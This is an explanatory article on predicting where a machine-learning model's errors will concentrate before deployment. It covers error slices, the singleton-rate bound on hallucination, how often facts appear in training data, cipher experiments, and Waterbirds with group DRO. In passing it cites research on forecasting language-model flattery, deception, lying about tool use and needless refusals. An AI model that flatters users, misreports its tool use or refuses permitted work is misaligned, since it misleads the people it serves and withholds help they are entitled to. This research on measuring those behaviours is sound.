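# Predicting where an AI model's errors will concentrate before it is deployed

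## What it means for errors to concentrate and to be predicted

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The errors that remain after a model has been trained, tested and deployed to real users are seldom spread evenly. A speech recogniser can work well for most speakers but badly for people with certain accents, and a chatbot can write grammatically but invent a stranger's birthday. Predicting where errors will concentrate means identifying these weak points before deployment, in time to change the training data, test more thoroughly or assign human reviewers where errors are likely.

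### How an average hides a slice

If a model misreads 5% of 10,000 X-rays, it makes 500 errors. If 2% of the X-rays (200) come from a portable machine and the model misreads 40% of those, they account for 80 of the errors. The other 9,800 account for 420, an error rate of 4.3%. The model is about nine times as likely to misread a portable X-ray, but its overall error rate is only 0.7 percentage points higher than it would be if the portable ones were as easy as the rest. Even if it misread every portable X-ray, its overall error rate would be just 6.2%.

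The same thing happens in real systems. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, trained models to mark short answers from a Californian school science test on a scale of 0 to 2. Fewer than 1% of the answers were top-mark answers by pupils still learning English. The models gave top marks less evenly between English learners and other pupils than the human markers had. For one test question, the researchers added 20 synthetic top-mark answers in the style of English learners to the training data. This reduced the extra gap in average marks that the model had introduced between the two groups from 0.028 to 0.008. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 90.17% to 90.22%, so it would not have revealed either the problem or the improvement.

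A *slice* is a subset of inputs that share a describable property, such as X-rays from a portable machine. An *error slice* is a slice on which the model does clearly worse than it does overall. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, write the condition as

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\mid S=1] \;>\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)] + \varepsilon$$

Here $f$ is the model, $X$ an input, $Y$ the right answer, and $\ell$ the loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. $S=1$ marks the inputs inside the slice, and $\varepsilon$ is a margin that the evaluator sets. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, both sides are error rates, and the portable X-rays qualify for any margin below 35 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also want the slice to be coherent, meaning that its members resemble one another in a way a person can interpret. Without this requirement,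 the set of all inputs the model got wrong would satisfy the definition, with an error rate of 100%, but it wouldn't help predict the next error.

The comparison group is also a choice. *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data* (2024) compares a slice with the rest of its class. Waterbirds photographed on land, for example, count as an error slice if the model does much worse on them than on waterbirds in general. This comparison keeps the overall difficulty of a class from hiding the weak spots within it.

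The size of a slice limits how reliably its error rate can be predicted. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that adding conditions to a slice can raise or lower its error rate but can never add examples, and that a pattern in a larger slice is more likely to hold on new data. Wang and colleagues calculated that, for a typical smaller question in their science test, an ordinary split into training, validation and test data would leave about three top-scoring English learners or fewer in the test set. With three examples, the observed error rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

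### Inputs and behaviours

Topic, format and the group of people an input comes from are *input dimensions*, and an evaluator can sort inputs by them before the model answers. Flattery, deception and invented facts are *behaviour dimensions*. They describe the response, so someone has to read it, and often there is no single right answer to compare it with.

Researchers get round this by setting a fixed list of behaviours and a rule for recognising each one. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tracks 16 behaviours using multiple-choice questions with exactly one bad option. In one question, a user asks for approval of a plan to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the bad option praises the plan warmly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracks 20 behaviours, ranging from sexual content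 to lying about tool use, and uses a second model to grade each reply.

Behaviours can concentrate on particular inputs. For example, a chatbot may flatter mostly when people show it their own plans. A full prediction would include both the behaviour and the slice of inputs where it concentrates, though much of the existing work forecasts only one of them.

### Why training should leave traces

If errors fell at random there would be nothing to predict. The main reason to expect a pattern is that standard training adjusts a model to make its *average* loss over the training examples as small as possible. Sort the examples into groups and that average becomes a weighted sum,

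$$\hat R = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat R_g$$

where $n_g$ of the $n$ examples belong to group $g$, and $\hat R_g$ is the average loss within that group. The gradient, which is the direction in which each training step moves the model, splits in the same proportions. A group with 2% of the examples supplies 2% of the weight. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, drew the consequence that minority groups tend to end up with higher loss.

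If one setting of the model suits every group, a rare group benefits from what the model learned on the common one. The rare group can do badly when the groups need different settings, or when it needs something the model cannot learn from the common group. Hashimoto and colleagues use a toy case in which the model must output a single number, the best output is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, and the loss is the squared distance. If the groups have shares of 98% and 2%, the number with the lowest average loss is −0.96. The common group then has a loss of 0.0016 and the rare group one of 3.84. The average is 0.078, which looks much better than the 1.0 that both groups would have if the model output zero.

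The shares can also change over time. In a simulation by the same researchers, users left a service in proportion to the errors they encountered, and the developer retrained the model on those who stayed. The model started with similar accuracy on two groups of equal size. After 500 rounds, one group had almost vanished from the data, and the model performed poorly on it.

Any correlation that lowers average loss is also worth learning, even if it has nothing to do with the task. If the background of a photograph agrees with the right label in 98% of training examples, a model that uses only the background scores 98%, and all its errors fall in the remaining 2%. Such a background is a *spurious feature*, a property that goes with the right answer in the training data without determining it. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that relying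 on a spurious feature can even improve test results, as long as the test data share the correlation. Their proof concerns linear regression with a penalty on large parameters. Without the penalty, and with enough data, the regression picks up essentially no spurious correlation, so fitting data does not automatically make a model rely on spurious features.

Another reason neural networks take the shortcut is that it is often easier to learn. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a small network learns a simple misleading feature before the more complicated true rule. Its accuracy then approaches 100% where the shortcut works and 0% where it fails. The full result requires counterexamples to be vanishingly rare. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that, when counterexamples make up a fixed share of the data,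 the network eventually learns the true rule without forgetting the shortcut.

For language models, the traces come from two stages of training. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that even error-free text would leave a model with predictable gaps at this stage. The model should do well on regularities that recur constantly, such as grammar, and badly on facts that lack repeated support, such as most people's birthdays. *Post-training* then uses example answers, human preferences or rewards to shape how the model behaves, and the traces it leaves depend on which responses it favours. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models more useful but also induces a habit of agreeing with the user,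 according to *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*.

Invented facts depend on both pretraining and post-training, so we can't attribute all weak inputs to the first and all bad behaviours to the second. Pretraining largely determines which facts a model is missing, but whether it then guesses or admits ignorance depends heavily on later choices. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who select models by their benchmark scores end up selecting for guessing.

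### Three moments for making a prediction

*Before training*, an evaluator has the data but no trained model. The evaluator can count how often groups, facts and phrasings occur, and look for patterns that a model might pick up. They still have to guess what the model will learn from these patterns, but they can correct the data easily, before anyone has built a faulty model. Chen and colleagues work at this stage, forecasting whether further training on a given dataset will make a given model more deceptive, more flattering and so on. Besides the data, their best method uses how often each behaviour arose in earlier training runs and how often the model already shows it.

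After training, the evaluator can observe real errors. The tests have to use held-out data (examples kept out of training) because, as Yu and colleagues note, large models fit their training data nearly perfectly and make few informative mistakes on it. Tests can reveal errors only on the kinds of input that someone included in them.

Before release, developers need to estimate how often the failures will happen in practice, which depends on what people will use the model for. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off before a reply, and have the new model write that reply. This tests the new model on a realistic mix of requests, unlike a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The method can still miss new kinds of use and very rare behaviour. Their test for unknown kinds of misbehaviour was designed to detect only those that occur in at least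 about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

The X-ray model shows why all three are useful. Before training, an evaluator could notice that only 2% of the images come from portable machines and suspect that the model will do poorly on them. Testing the trained model would then show a 40% error rate on those images. If the evaluator also learns that the hospital buying the model takes half its X-rays with portable machines, they can calculate an expected error rate of 22% there, which they could not have done from the original 5% overall error rate alone.

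### What makes a prediction useful

In machine learning, a "prediction" is usually just a model's output. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the scientific sense, a testable expectation whose success or failure is evidence about whether anyone understood the system. Predicting errors requires the scientific sense. "The model may struggle with unusual inputs" does not qualify because no result could refute it.

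A useful prediction names the slice or behaviour in advance and includes a rule for deciding whether it came true. Chen and colleagues count a behaviour as having appeared only if it rises by a statistically significant amount and by more than the same model drifts when trained on harmless data. Williams and colleagues finalised their main forecasts for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, although those forecasts used a method that was changed after the model's release.

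A prediction should also beat a stated baseline, preferably one that is easy to compute. Williams and colleagues compared their method with two baselines. The first used prompts on which earlier models had failed, and their method gave better estimates in 6 of the 9 categories where a comparison was possible. The second assumed that each behaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model. Their method beat this baseline in 11 of 20 categories but did no better on average. Without the second comparison, the forecasts would have looked considerably better than they were.

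### Scoring forecasts

Suppose two forecasters each give, for each of five behaviours, the probability that it will become more common after training, and only flattery does. The *base rate*, how often the outcome occurs overall, is one in five. The last column shows the forecasts of someone who knows only the base rate and gives every behaviour a probability of 20%.

| Behaviour | Did it rise? | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Always 20% |
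|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | No | 40% | 90% | 20% |
| Flattery | Yes | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| Deception | No | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Needless refusals | No | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Insults | No | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.136 | 0.320 | 0.160 |

*AUROC* is the chance that a forecaster ranks a random case that happened above a random case that did not, with ties counting half. A and B both rank flattery, the one behaviour that rose, above three of the four that did not, so each scores 0.75. Guessing would score 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so B's score is not lowered by forecasts that are much too high.

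The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. For A that is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) ÷ 5 = 0.136. B does worse than the person who always says 20%, and worse than even a constant forecast of 50%, which would score 0.25.

B's problem is *calibration*. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them should happen. Five cases are far too few to check this properly, but there was one rise, and B's probabilities add up to 3.2 expected rises while A's add up to exactly one. Calibration is not enough by itself either. Giving every behaviour a 20% chance would be perfectly calibrated here, but it would not help anyone decide which behaviour to investigate.

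Accuracy is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. Only about 22% of the behaviours appeared in Chen and colleagues' test cases, so a forecaster who always answers "no" is right about 78% of the time. In the same study, a leading language model given four useful signals about each case reached an AUROC of 0.785, close to the 0.801 of the researchers' own forecaster. But its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.206 against their 0.134. Forecasting 22% for every case would have scored about 0.17, so the language model ranked the cases well but gave less accurate probabilities than that constant forecast.

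Someone deciding which behaviours to test first needs only the ranking, but someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs accurate probabilities. For very rare behaviours, forecasters predict a rate instead of a yes or no, and squared differences stop being informative because rates of 2 and 10 per 100,000 differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Williams and colleagues therefore also report the factor by which a forecast misses, which is five in that example.

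## Predicting errors from how common things are in the training data

The easiest way to predict a model's errors is to count how often things occur in its training data, since the model should make more errors on things that rarely appear there. For one kind of error, the invented fact, a theorem converts a count into an error rate.

### Facts that appear only once

The theorem uses the *Good-Turing estimate*, a statistical method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies and wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a species not yet in the collection. The estimate is the number of species with exactly one specimen divided by the number of butterflies caught. To see why it works, take out any butterfly and check whether the other 99 include its species. They will unless it was the only specimen. If 20 species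 have only one specimen, each of those 20 butterflies would have been a new species if it had been caught last, so 20% is a sensible guess for the next catch.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, applied this reasoning to facts. They call a question a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once. The *singleton rate* is the number of singletons divided by the number of training statements of that kind. If a model's training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%. The rate is a share of statements, so it would still be 20% if the other 8,000 statements were all about the same 500 celebrities, even though 80% of the people would then have their birthday stated only once.

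By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about someone whose birthday the model has never seen. Nobody can work out a birthday from other facts, so a model that guesses a date for these people will be wrong 364 times out of 365. If the model has memorised every birthday it saw and gives dates as often as its training text does, its error rate will be 20% × 364/365, or just under 20%.

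These errors fall on people who don't appear in the training data at all, so an evaluator looking for them would start with names that are missing from the data. The model in this example has memorised the 2,000 people who appear once, and their number only measures how common the missing people are.

### What the theorem guarantees

The 20% above is an estimate. Kalai and colleagues also prove a guaranteed minimum. With probability at least 99%, any method of training on $N$ statements gives a model whose error rate satisfies

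$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

Here sr is the singleton rate and $|E_c|$ is the number of plausible wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. The term with $N$ allows for chance variation in the sample. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is.

They also show that an efficient training method exists whose model is perfectly calibrated ($\delta = 0$) and, again with probability at least 99%, has an error rate of at most

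$$\text{sr} - \frac{\text{sr}}{\max_c |E_c| + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt N}$$

The size of the dataset matters a great deal here. The table keeps the singleton rate at 20% and assumes perfect calibration.

| Birthday statements | Allowance for chance in the lower bound | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Error rate that some method can stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | none | 32.9% |
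| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |

For the 10,000 statements in the example, the lower bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. It rises above zero only at about 330,000 statements. With 100 million, both bounds are close to the singleton rate. Even then, the singleton rate is closer to a minimum error rate than to a prediction, because the upper bound describes one well-chosen method and an actual model can do worse.

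The bound also depends on the number of possible wrong answers. A true-or-false question has only one, which makes the second term 2 and the bound useless. This is reasonable, since a model can get half of such questions right by guessing.

The proof also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that no answer gives a clue to any other. It assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that people ask about things in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when real data break these conditions. For example, if users ask about their neighbours more often than the web mentions them, a larger share of questions will be about people who are not in the training data.

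Calibration is the condition that a developer can change. For birthdays, $\delta$ is measured on the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. It is the difference between how often the model produces these answers and how often they occur in the training text. If $\delta$ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all these answers by a single factor would lower the training loss, so a well-trained base model (one that has only been through pretraining) should have a small $\delta$.

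A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it abstains far more often than its training text does, so its $\delta$ is large and the bound allows an error rate of zero. The same is true of a database that answers a fixed list of questions and declines all others. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable in language models. The theorem predicts errors for a calibrated base model that abstains no more often than people do in its training text. Post-training can teach a model to abstain more.

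### Testing the theorem in a small world

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the theorem, which left out questions and abstentions. They took 20,000 true film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some records more than others, drew 5,000 for training, and trained a *bigram model*, which chooses each item based only on the one before it. They counted a generated record as a hallucination if it matched none of the 20,000.

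When a few records dominated the data, as famous people dominate the web, hallucinations rose almost linearly from about 0% to 45% as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 80%. Using the singleton rate itself as the forecast would have given a figure 35 percentage points too high when that rate was 80%. This is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because the models trained on more singletons were also worse calibrated.

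Miao and Kearns then deliberately changed the calibration. They counted some training records twice, which made the model overconfident about those records without changing the singleton rate. Hallucinations fell by as much as half. So two developers whose training data has the same singleton rate can have quite different error rates, depending on how they treat duplicates.

The 45% probably doesn't carry over to larger models. A bigram model predicts each item from only the one before it, so after the genre it picks a year from all the films in that genre, regardless of which film it is describing. A modern language model wouldn't make this mistake. However, the trend also appeared when Miao and Kearns gave Google's Gemini more than a thousand invented statements in its prompt and asked for more. The hallucination rate rose as the singleton rate increased from 10% to 90%.

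Gemini showed no such trend when the number of repetitions was drawn from a bell curve, and the bigram model showed only a weak one. With a bell curve, the singleton rate could only vary between about 70% and 90%. An evaluator could reasonably use the rate to decide that birthdays are riskier than capital cities, but shouldn't expect it to separate two categories with rates of 75% and 85%.

### Counting documents in open corpora

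The theorem does not cover facts that a model has seen a few times. To study those, researchers need models whose entire training corpus is public. In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues linked accuracy in arithmetic to how often the numbers occur. Kandpal and colleagues did the same for general knowledge in 2023, and newer open models allow more accurate counts.

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied nanochat, a family of small language models trained on 97 million public web documents. For each of about 14,000 test questions, they retrieved the 100 most promising documents and kept those that contained the answer. A second model then checked whether the passage answered the question, since "Paris" might refer to a song. About two thirds of the questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, had an answer in the corpus.

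The 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat model answered 19.6% of questions correctly when the answer was in its training corpus and 0.8% when it was not. The model was therefore almost certain to fail when the answer was missing, but it also got most questions wrong when the answer was present. These figures mean that about 61% of its wrong answers were to questions its training data had answered.

How often the answer appeared helps explain those remaining errors. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers appeared in 51 or more documents as on questions whose answers appeared in 1 to 5. The smallest model, with 561 million parameters, didn't show this pattern, but it got at most 1.4% of the supported questions right, which left very few correct answers for frequency to explain.

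*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained 12 models on English Wikipedia and labelled every mention of a person, place or thing in the text. The labels matter because "Buffalo" can be a city, an animal or a football team, and a sentence about the team may only call it "they". Among passages found by searching for names, including known aliases and ignoring capital letters, the share that were relevant fell as low as 27%, while with the labels it stayed above 97%. Inaccurate counts of how often something appears in the training data could easily hide a real link between frequency and accuracy.

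The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy best, ahead of counts of either one alone and Wikipedia page views, which researchers often use as a measure of fame. The models were right on about 66% of questions where the subject and answer often appeared together, but on only 7.4% of all questions. Making the models larger helped mainly with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages.

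Frequency didn't fully determine which facts a model retained. Comparing checkpoints taken during training, Gottesman and colleagues found that the largest model they studied learned 8% of the facts that appeared in only 1 to 10 passages between two checkpoints. It also forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than 1,000. Wording may be part of the reason. Among very frequent facts, the text more often spelled out both names for those the model got right, instead of using "he" or "the 47th president". The researchers didn't rewrite any text to check whether this was the cause.

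### What search and post-training change

A model that can look things up depends less on its memory. When Gu and colleagues gave the 1.9-billion-parameter model a passage containing the answer, its accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 19.6% to 46.8%. Accuracy also rose less steeply with frequency in the training data, especially on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

Accuracy still depended partly on the training data. Given the original SQuAD passage, the same model answered 67.2% of questions correctly if the answer was also in its training data and 55.4% if it wasn't. Search also introduces errors. Adding irrelevant passages lowered accuracy, most of all when the useful passage was between irrelevant ones. An evaluator of a model with search therefore has to check how common a fact is in both the training data and the collection the model searches.

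Post-training affects how a model fails on rare topics. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on rare knowledge, describes how post-training can lead models to hedge or decline on obscure topics, because it penalizes wrong answers more than cautious ones. The same rare topic might then get invented answers from one model and needless refusals from another. A test that only checks for false statements would miss the refusals.

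In their survey, Badhe and colleagues extend rarity beyond individual facts to categories an evaluator can name in advance, such as dialects, languages with little online text, regional holidays, local laws, rare diseases and events after the training data end. They treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for a topic to count as long-tail knowledge. They cite a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms, so supplying information doesn't always make up for scarce training data.

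### Is frequency just a sign of difficulty?

Rare things may also be inherently harder. An obscure disease might be difficult to diagnose however often the training text mentions it. Counting mentions would then still predict errors, but adding examples might not remove them. Researchers can test this by changing how often things appear in the training data while keeping the task the same.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, used how often names appear in training data to predict errors on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but France appears about three times as often in the training data they examined, so a model that picks the more common name will get the question wrong.

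Researchers trained small language models from scratch on natural text plus a little synthetic text containing correct comparisons. At regular intervals during training, they fitted a statistical model to predict which of two countries the language model would choose when asked to compare their sizes. The predictors were the ratio of the countries' mention counts, their order in the question, and the ratio of their true sizes. The researchers removed each predictor in turn and measured how much worse the predictions became, to find out which one the language model was relying on.

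With 0.1% synthetic text, the language models first favoured the more frequent name, then whichever name was in a particular position, and only later the right answer. When Chan and colleagues selected natural text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the early preference for frequent names became much weaker. It nearly disappeared when the synthetic text was balanced in the same way. Comparing Brazil with France was no harder than before, so difficulty can't explain the change. But selecting text this way also changes its subject matter, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the two effects.

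Larger countries tend to be mentioned more often, with a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of area and mention count. A model that picks the more familiar country as the larger one is therefore often right, and its errors are concentrated on pairs where the less familiar country is larger. In the small models, accuracy on those pairs was still lower late in training.

Larger models went through the phases in much the same order. Chan and colleagues examined OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 18 versions of the task. At the first available checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of the 18. On the question of which country is larger, the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models eventually learned to compare areas. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never did. Their choices continued to depend on the order of the names, so mention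 counts alone would have mispredicted where their errors fell.

### Predicting errors from the training task

All these methods count particular facts or names. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, instead started from the fact that pretraining rewards predicting the next word, and worked out what kinds of task this should make difficult. They predicted that language models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity. They also predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, and to a lesser extent when the input is.

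The prediction about answers is surprising for a task with only one right answer, such as decoding a cipher. McCoy and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

$$P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;P(\text{output})$$

In a cipher, the first factor is how well a candidate sentence fits the coded message, and the second is how common the sentence is in general. Only one sentence fits perfectly, so the second factor wouldn't matter if a neural network learned the first exactly. But networks rarely do, and they give some probability to sentences that nearly fit. A network can then choose a common sentence that nearly fits over the rare one that is correct.

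In a *shift cipher*, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". The method is the same for all 25 shifts, but people use some more than others. People on online forums hide spoilers with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for an example. These were the three most common shifts in a large public sample of web text.

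GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3. It decoded only 2% with a shift of 2, although a person who could undo shifts of 1 and 3 would have no trouble with 2. On the remaining shifts, it decoded about half of the messages for 13 and less than 3% for each of the others.

Other pairs of tasks gave similar results:

| Task for GPT-4 | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
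|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an acronym | First letter of each word | 76% | Second letter of each word | 3% |
| Apply a formula | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Write in a secret language | Pig Latin | 39% | An invented variant with a different ending | 13% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

GPT-4 had trouble with reverse sorting only where the reversed order was rare in the web sample. McCoy and colleagues had it sort numbers as well as words, to check whether sorting backwards is simply harder. In the web sample, "alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common as "reverse alphabetical order", while ascending and descending order come up about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

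### Predicting which wrong answer appears

To test how the likelihood of the correct answer affects accuracy, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site and made two less likely versions of each. For the first, they swapped some words for unlikely ones of the same length, and for the second, they shuffled the first into nonsense. They encoded all three versions by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, so the decoding task was the same each time. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was nonsense.

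In another test they changed a single word, so that a sentence about a bridge ended in "their owl" instead of "their own". When GPT-4 was given the sentence in code, it wrote "own". Across all the test sentences, both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 produced the more probable sentence more often than the correct one. The theory had predicted both where errors would occur and which wrong answer to expect.

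The likelihood of the input mattered less, as predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences with a shift of 13, it succeeded on 21% of likely sentences and 11% of unlikely ones. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

Counting gives another way to separate frequency from difficulty, because longer lists are harder to count but round numbers are more common in text. McCoy and colleagues gave the models lists of 1 to 100 words or letters. For GPT-4 on words, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how often the right number occurs in web text and 0.70 with the number's size. They then compared numbers such as 30 with their less common neighbours, keeping the average list length the same. Accuracy was much higher on the common numbers, and GPT-4 answered 30 when it was given 29 letters.

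An evaluator could apply the same reasoning to a new use, such as copying serial numbers or proofreading quotations. The theory predicts that errors will concentrate where the correct text looks like a mistake, and that the wrong answers will look more natural than the right ones, which makes them hard for a human reviewer to spot. The evaluator could also score inputs or answers by the probability a language model assigns to them, which requires no access to the training data.

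### Whether reasoning models still show the pattern

GPT-4 had to give its answers directly. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps first, and developers train them to reach correct results, so there is good reason to expect next-word prediction to influence them less. Letter counting shows how much intermediate steps can help. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and found one. Counting how often facts appear in the training data would not have predicted that difference.

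McCoy and colleagues repeated part of their study on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning* (2024). The accuracy gap between common and rare tasks nearly vanished. For example, o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% when forming them from second letters. But the likelihood of the answer still affected accuracy, which on the shift cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

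A score close to 100% can hide a difference in difficulty, so researchers also tested o1 on harder versions of some tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. On ciphers with less likely answers, it did better with a shift of 13 than with the rarer shift of 12. It also used far more reasoning tokens (the pieces of text in its intermediate steps) on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even where accuracy was the same. If a model needs much more reasoning for one version of a task, evaluators can look for errors in that version when the task gets harder or the model has fewer tokens to reason with.

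*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) provides similar evidence from tests of two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, on shift ciphers. R1 solved the decoding task, but its reasoning was very long and kept returning to the doubt that its answer "does not make sense in English". McCoy and colleagues had predicted this pull towards likely text, which R1 overcame here by working through written steps. R1 then failed to encode a text with a shift of 3. The R1 results come from a quick trial soon after the model's release, so they illustrate the problem but don't give an error rate.

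Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so evaluators should not expect a current one to fail on simple ciphers at the rates above. The order of difficulty is more likely to last, because McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some versions of a task would be harder than others. A model that gets every version right neither confirms nor refutes this claim. To test it on a new model, an evaluator has to make the task hard enough to produce some errors, then check whether they fall mainly on the unlikely cases.

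### Counting without the corpus

Developers of the best-known models keep their training data private, so outsiders have to count how often things appear in other text. McCoy and colleagues used public collections of web text as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data. Their counts correctly identified the three cipher shifts that GPT-4 could decode, but not which of the three it handled best. A shift of 13 was by far the most common of the three in the public text, yet GPT-4 handled it worst. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's data may contain a different mix of forum posts and explanatory articles.

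A stand-in for the training data can work for general knowledge too. The passage counts that Gottesman and colleagues took from Wikipedia also tracked the accuracy of models trained on much broader data. Facts that are common in one large collection of text are usually common in another, so outsiders can roughly rank topics by how familiar they are to a model.

The singleton rate is much harder to estimate from outside. It depends on whether a fact appears once, twice or never in one particular corpus, and a single obituary can change that count. It also depends on whether the developer removed duplicates before training. Only the developer, or someone with access from the developer, can count how often each fact appears.

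## Finding misleading correlations in labelled training data

Even a feature that appears in thousands of training examples, such as the background of a photograph or a word in a review, can mislead a model if it usually comes with the same label (the right answer attached to each example). To find these spurious features, an evaluator has to count how often each feature occurs with each label.

### Landbirds, waterbirds and their backgrounds

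The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. A model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, gives the number of training images in each group and the accuracy of one model after ordinary training:

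| Group | Training images | Share of images with that background | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 85.2% | 93.6% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 14.8% | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.6% | 57.3% |

Someone could have predicted the order of the accuracies from the counts alone. A model that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, and wrong on all 240 birds in unusual surroundings. The counts also suggest that the model will do worse on waterbirds on land than on landbirds on water, because a land background predicts the type of bird more reliably. Fewer than one in 60 birds on land is a waterbird, while about one in seven birds on water is a landbird.

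Training accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The model that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 60.0%. Another of their models, which saw each training image only once, scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group. These scores are close to what a model would get by using the background alone.

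The average accuracy also depends on the mix of test images. Kumar reports an overall accuracy of 85.8% for the model in the table, on a test set that puts half of each kind of bird on each background. Weighting the same four accuracies by each group's share of the training data gives an average of 97.0%.

### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

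$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \hat R_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\hat R_g$ for the average training loss in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high, so that the group's examples change the parameters more.

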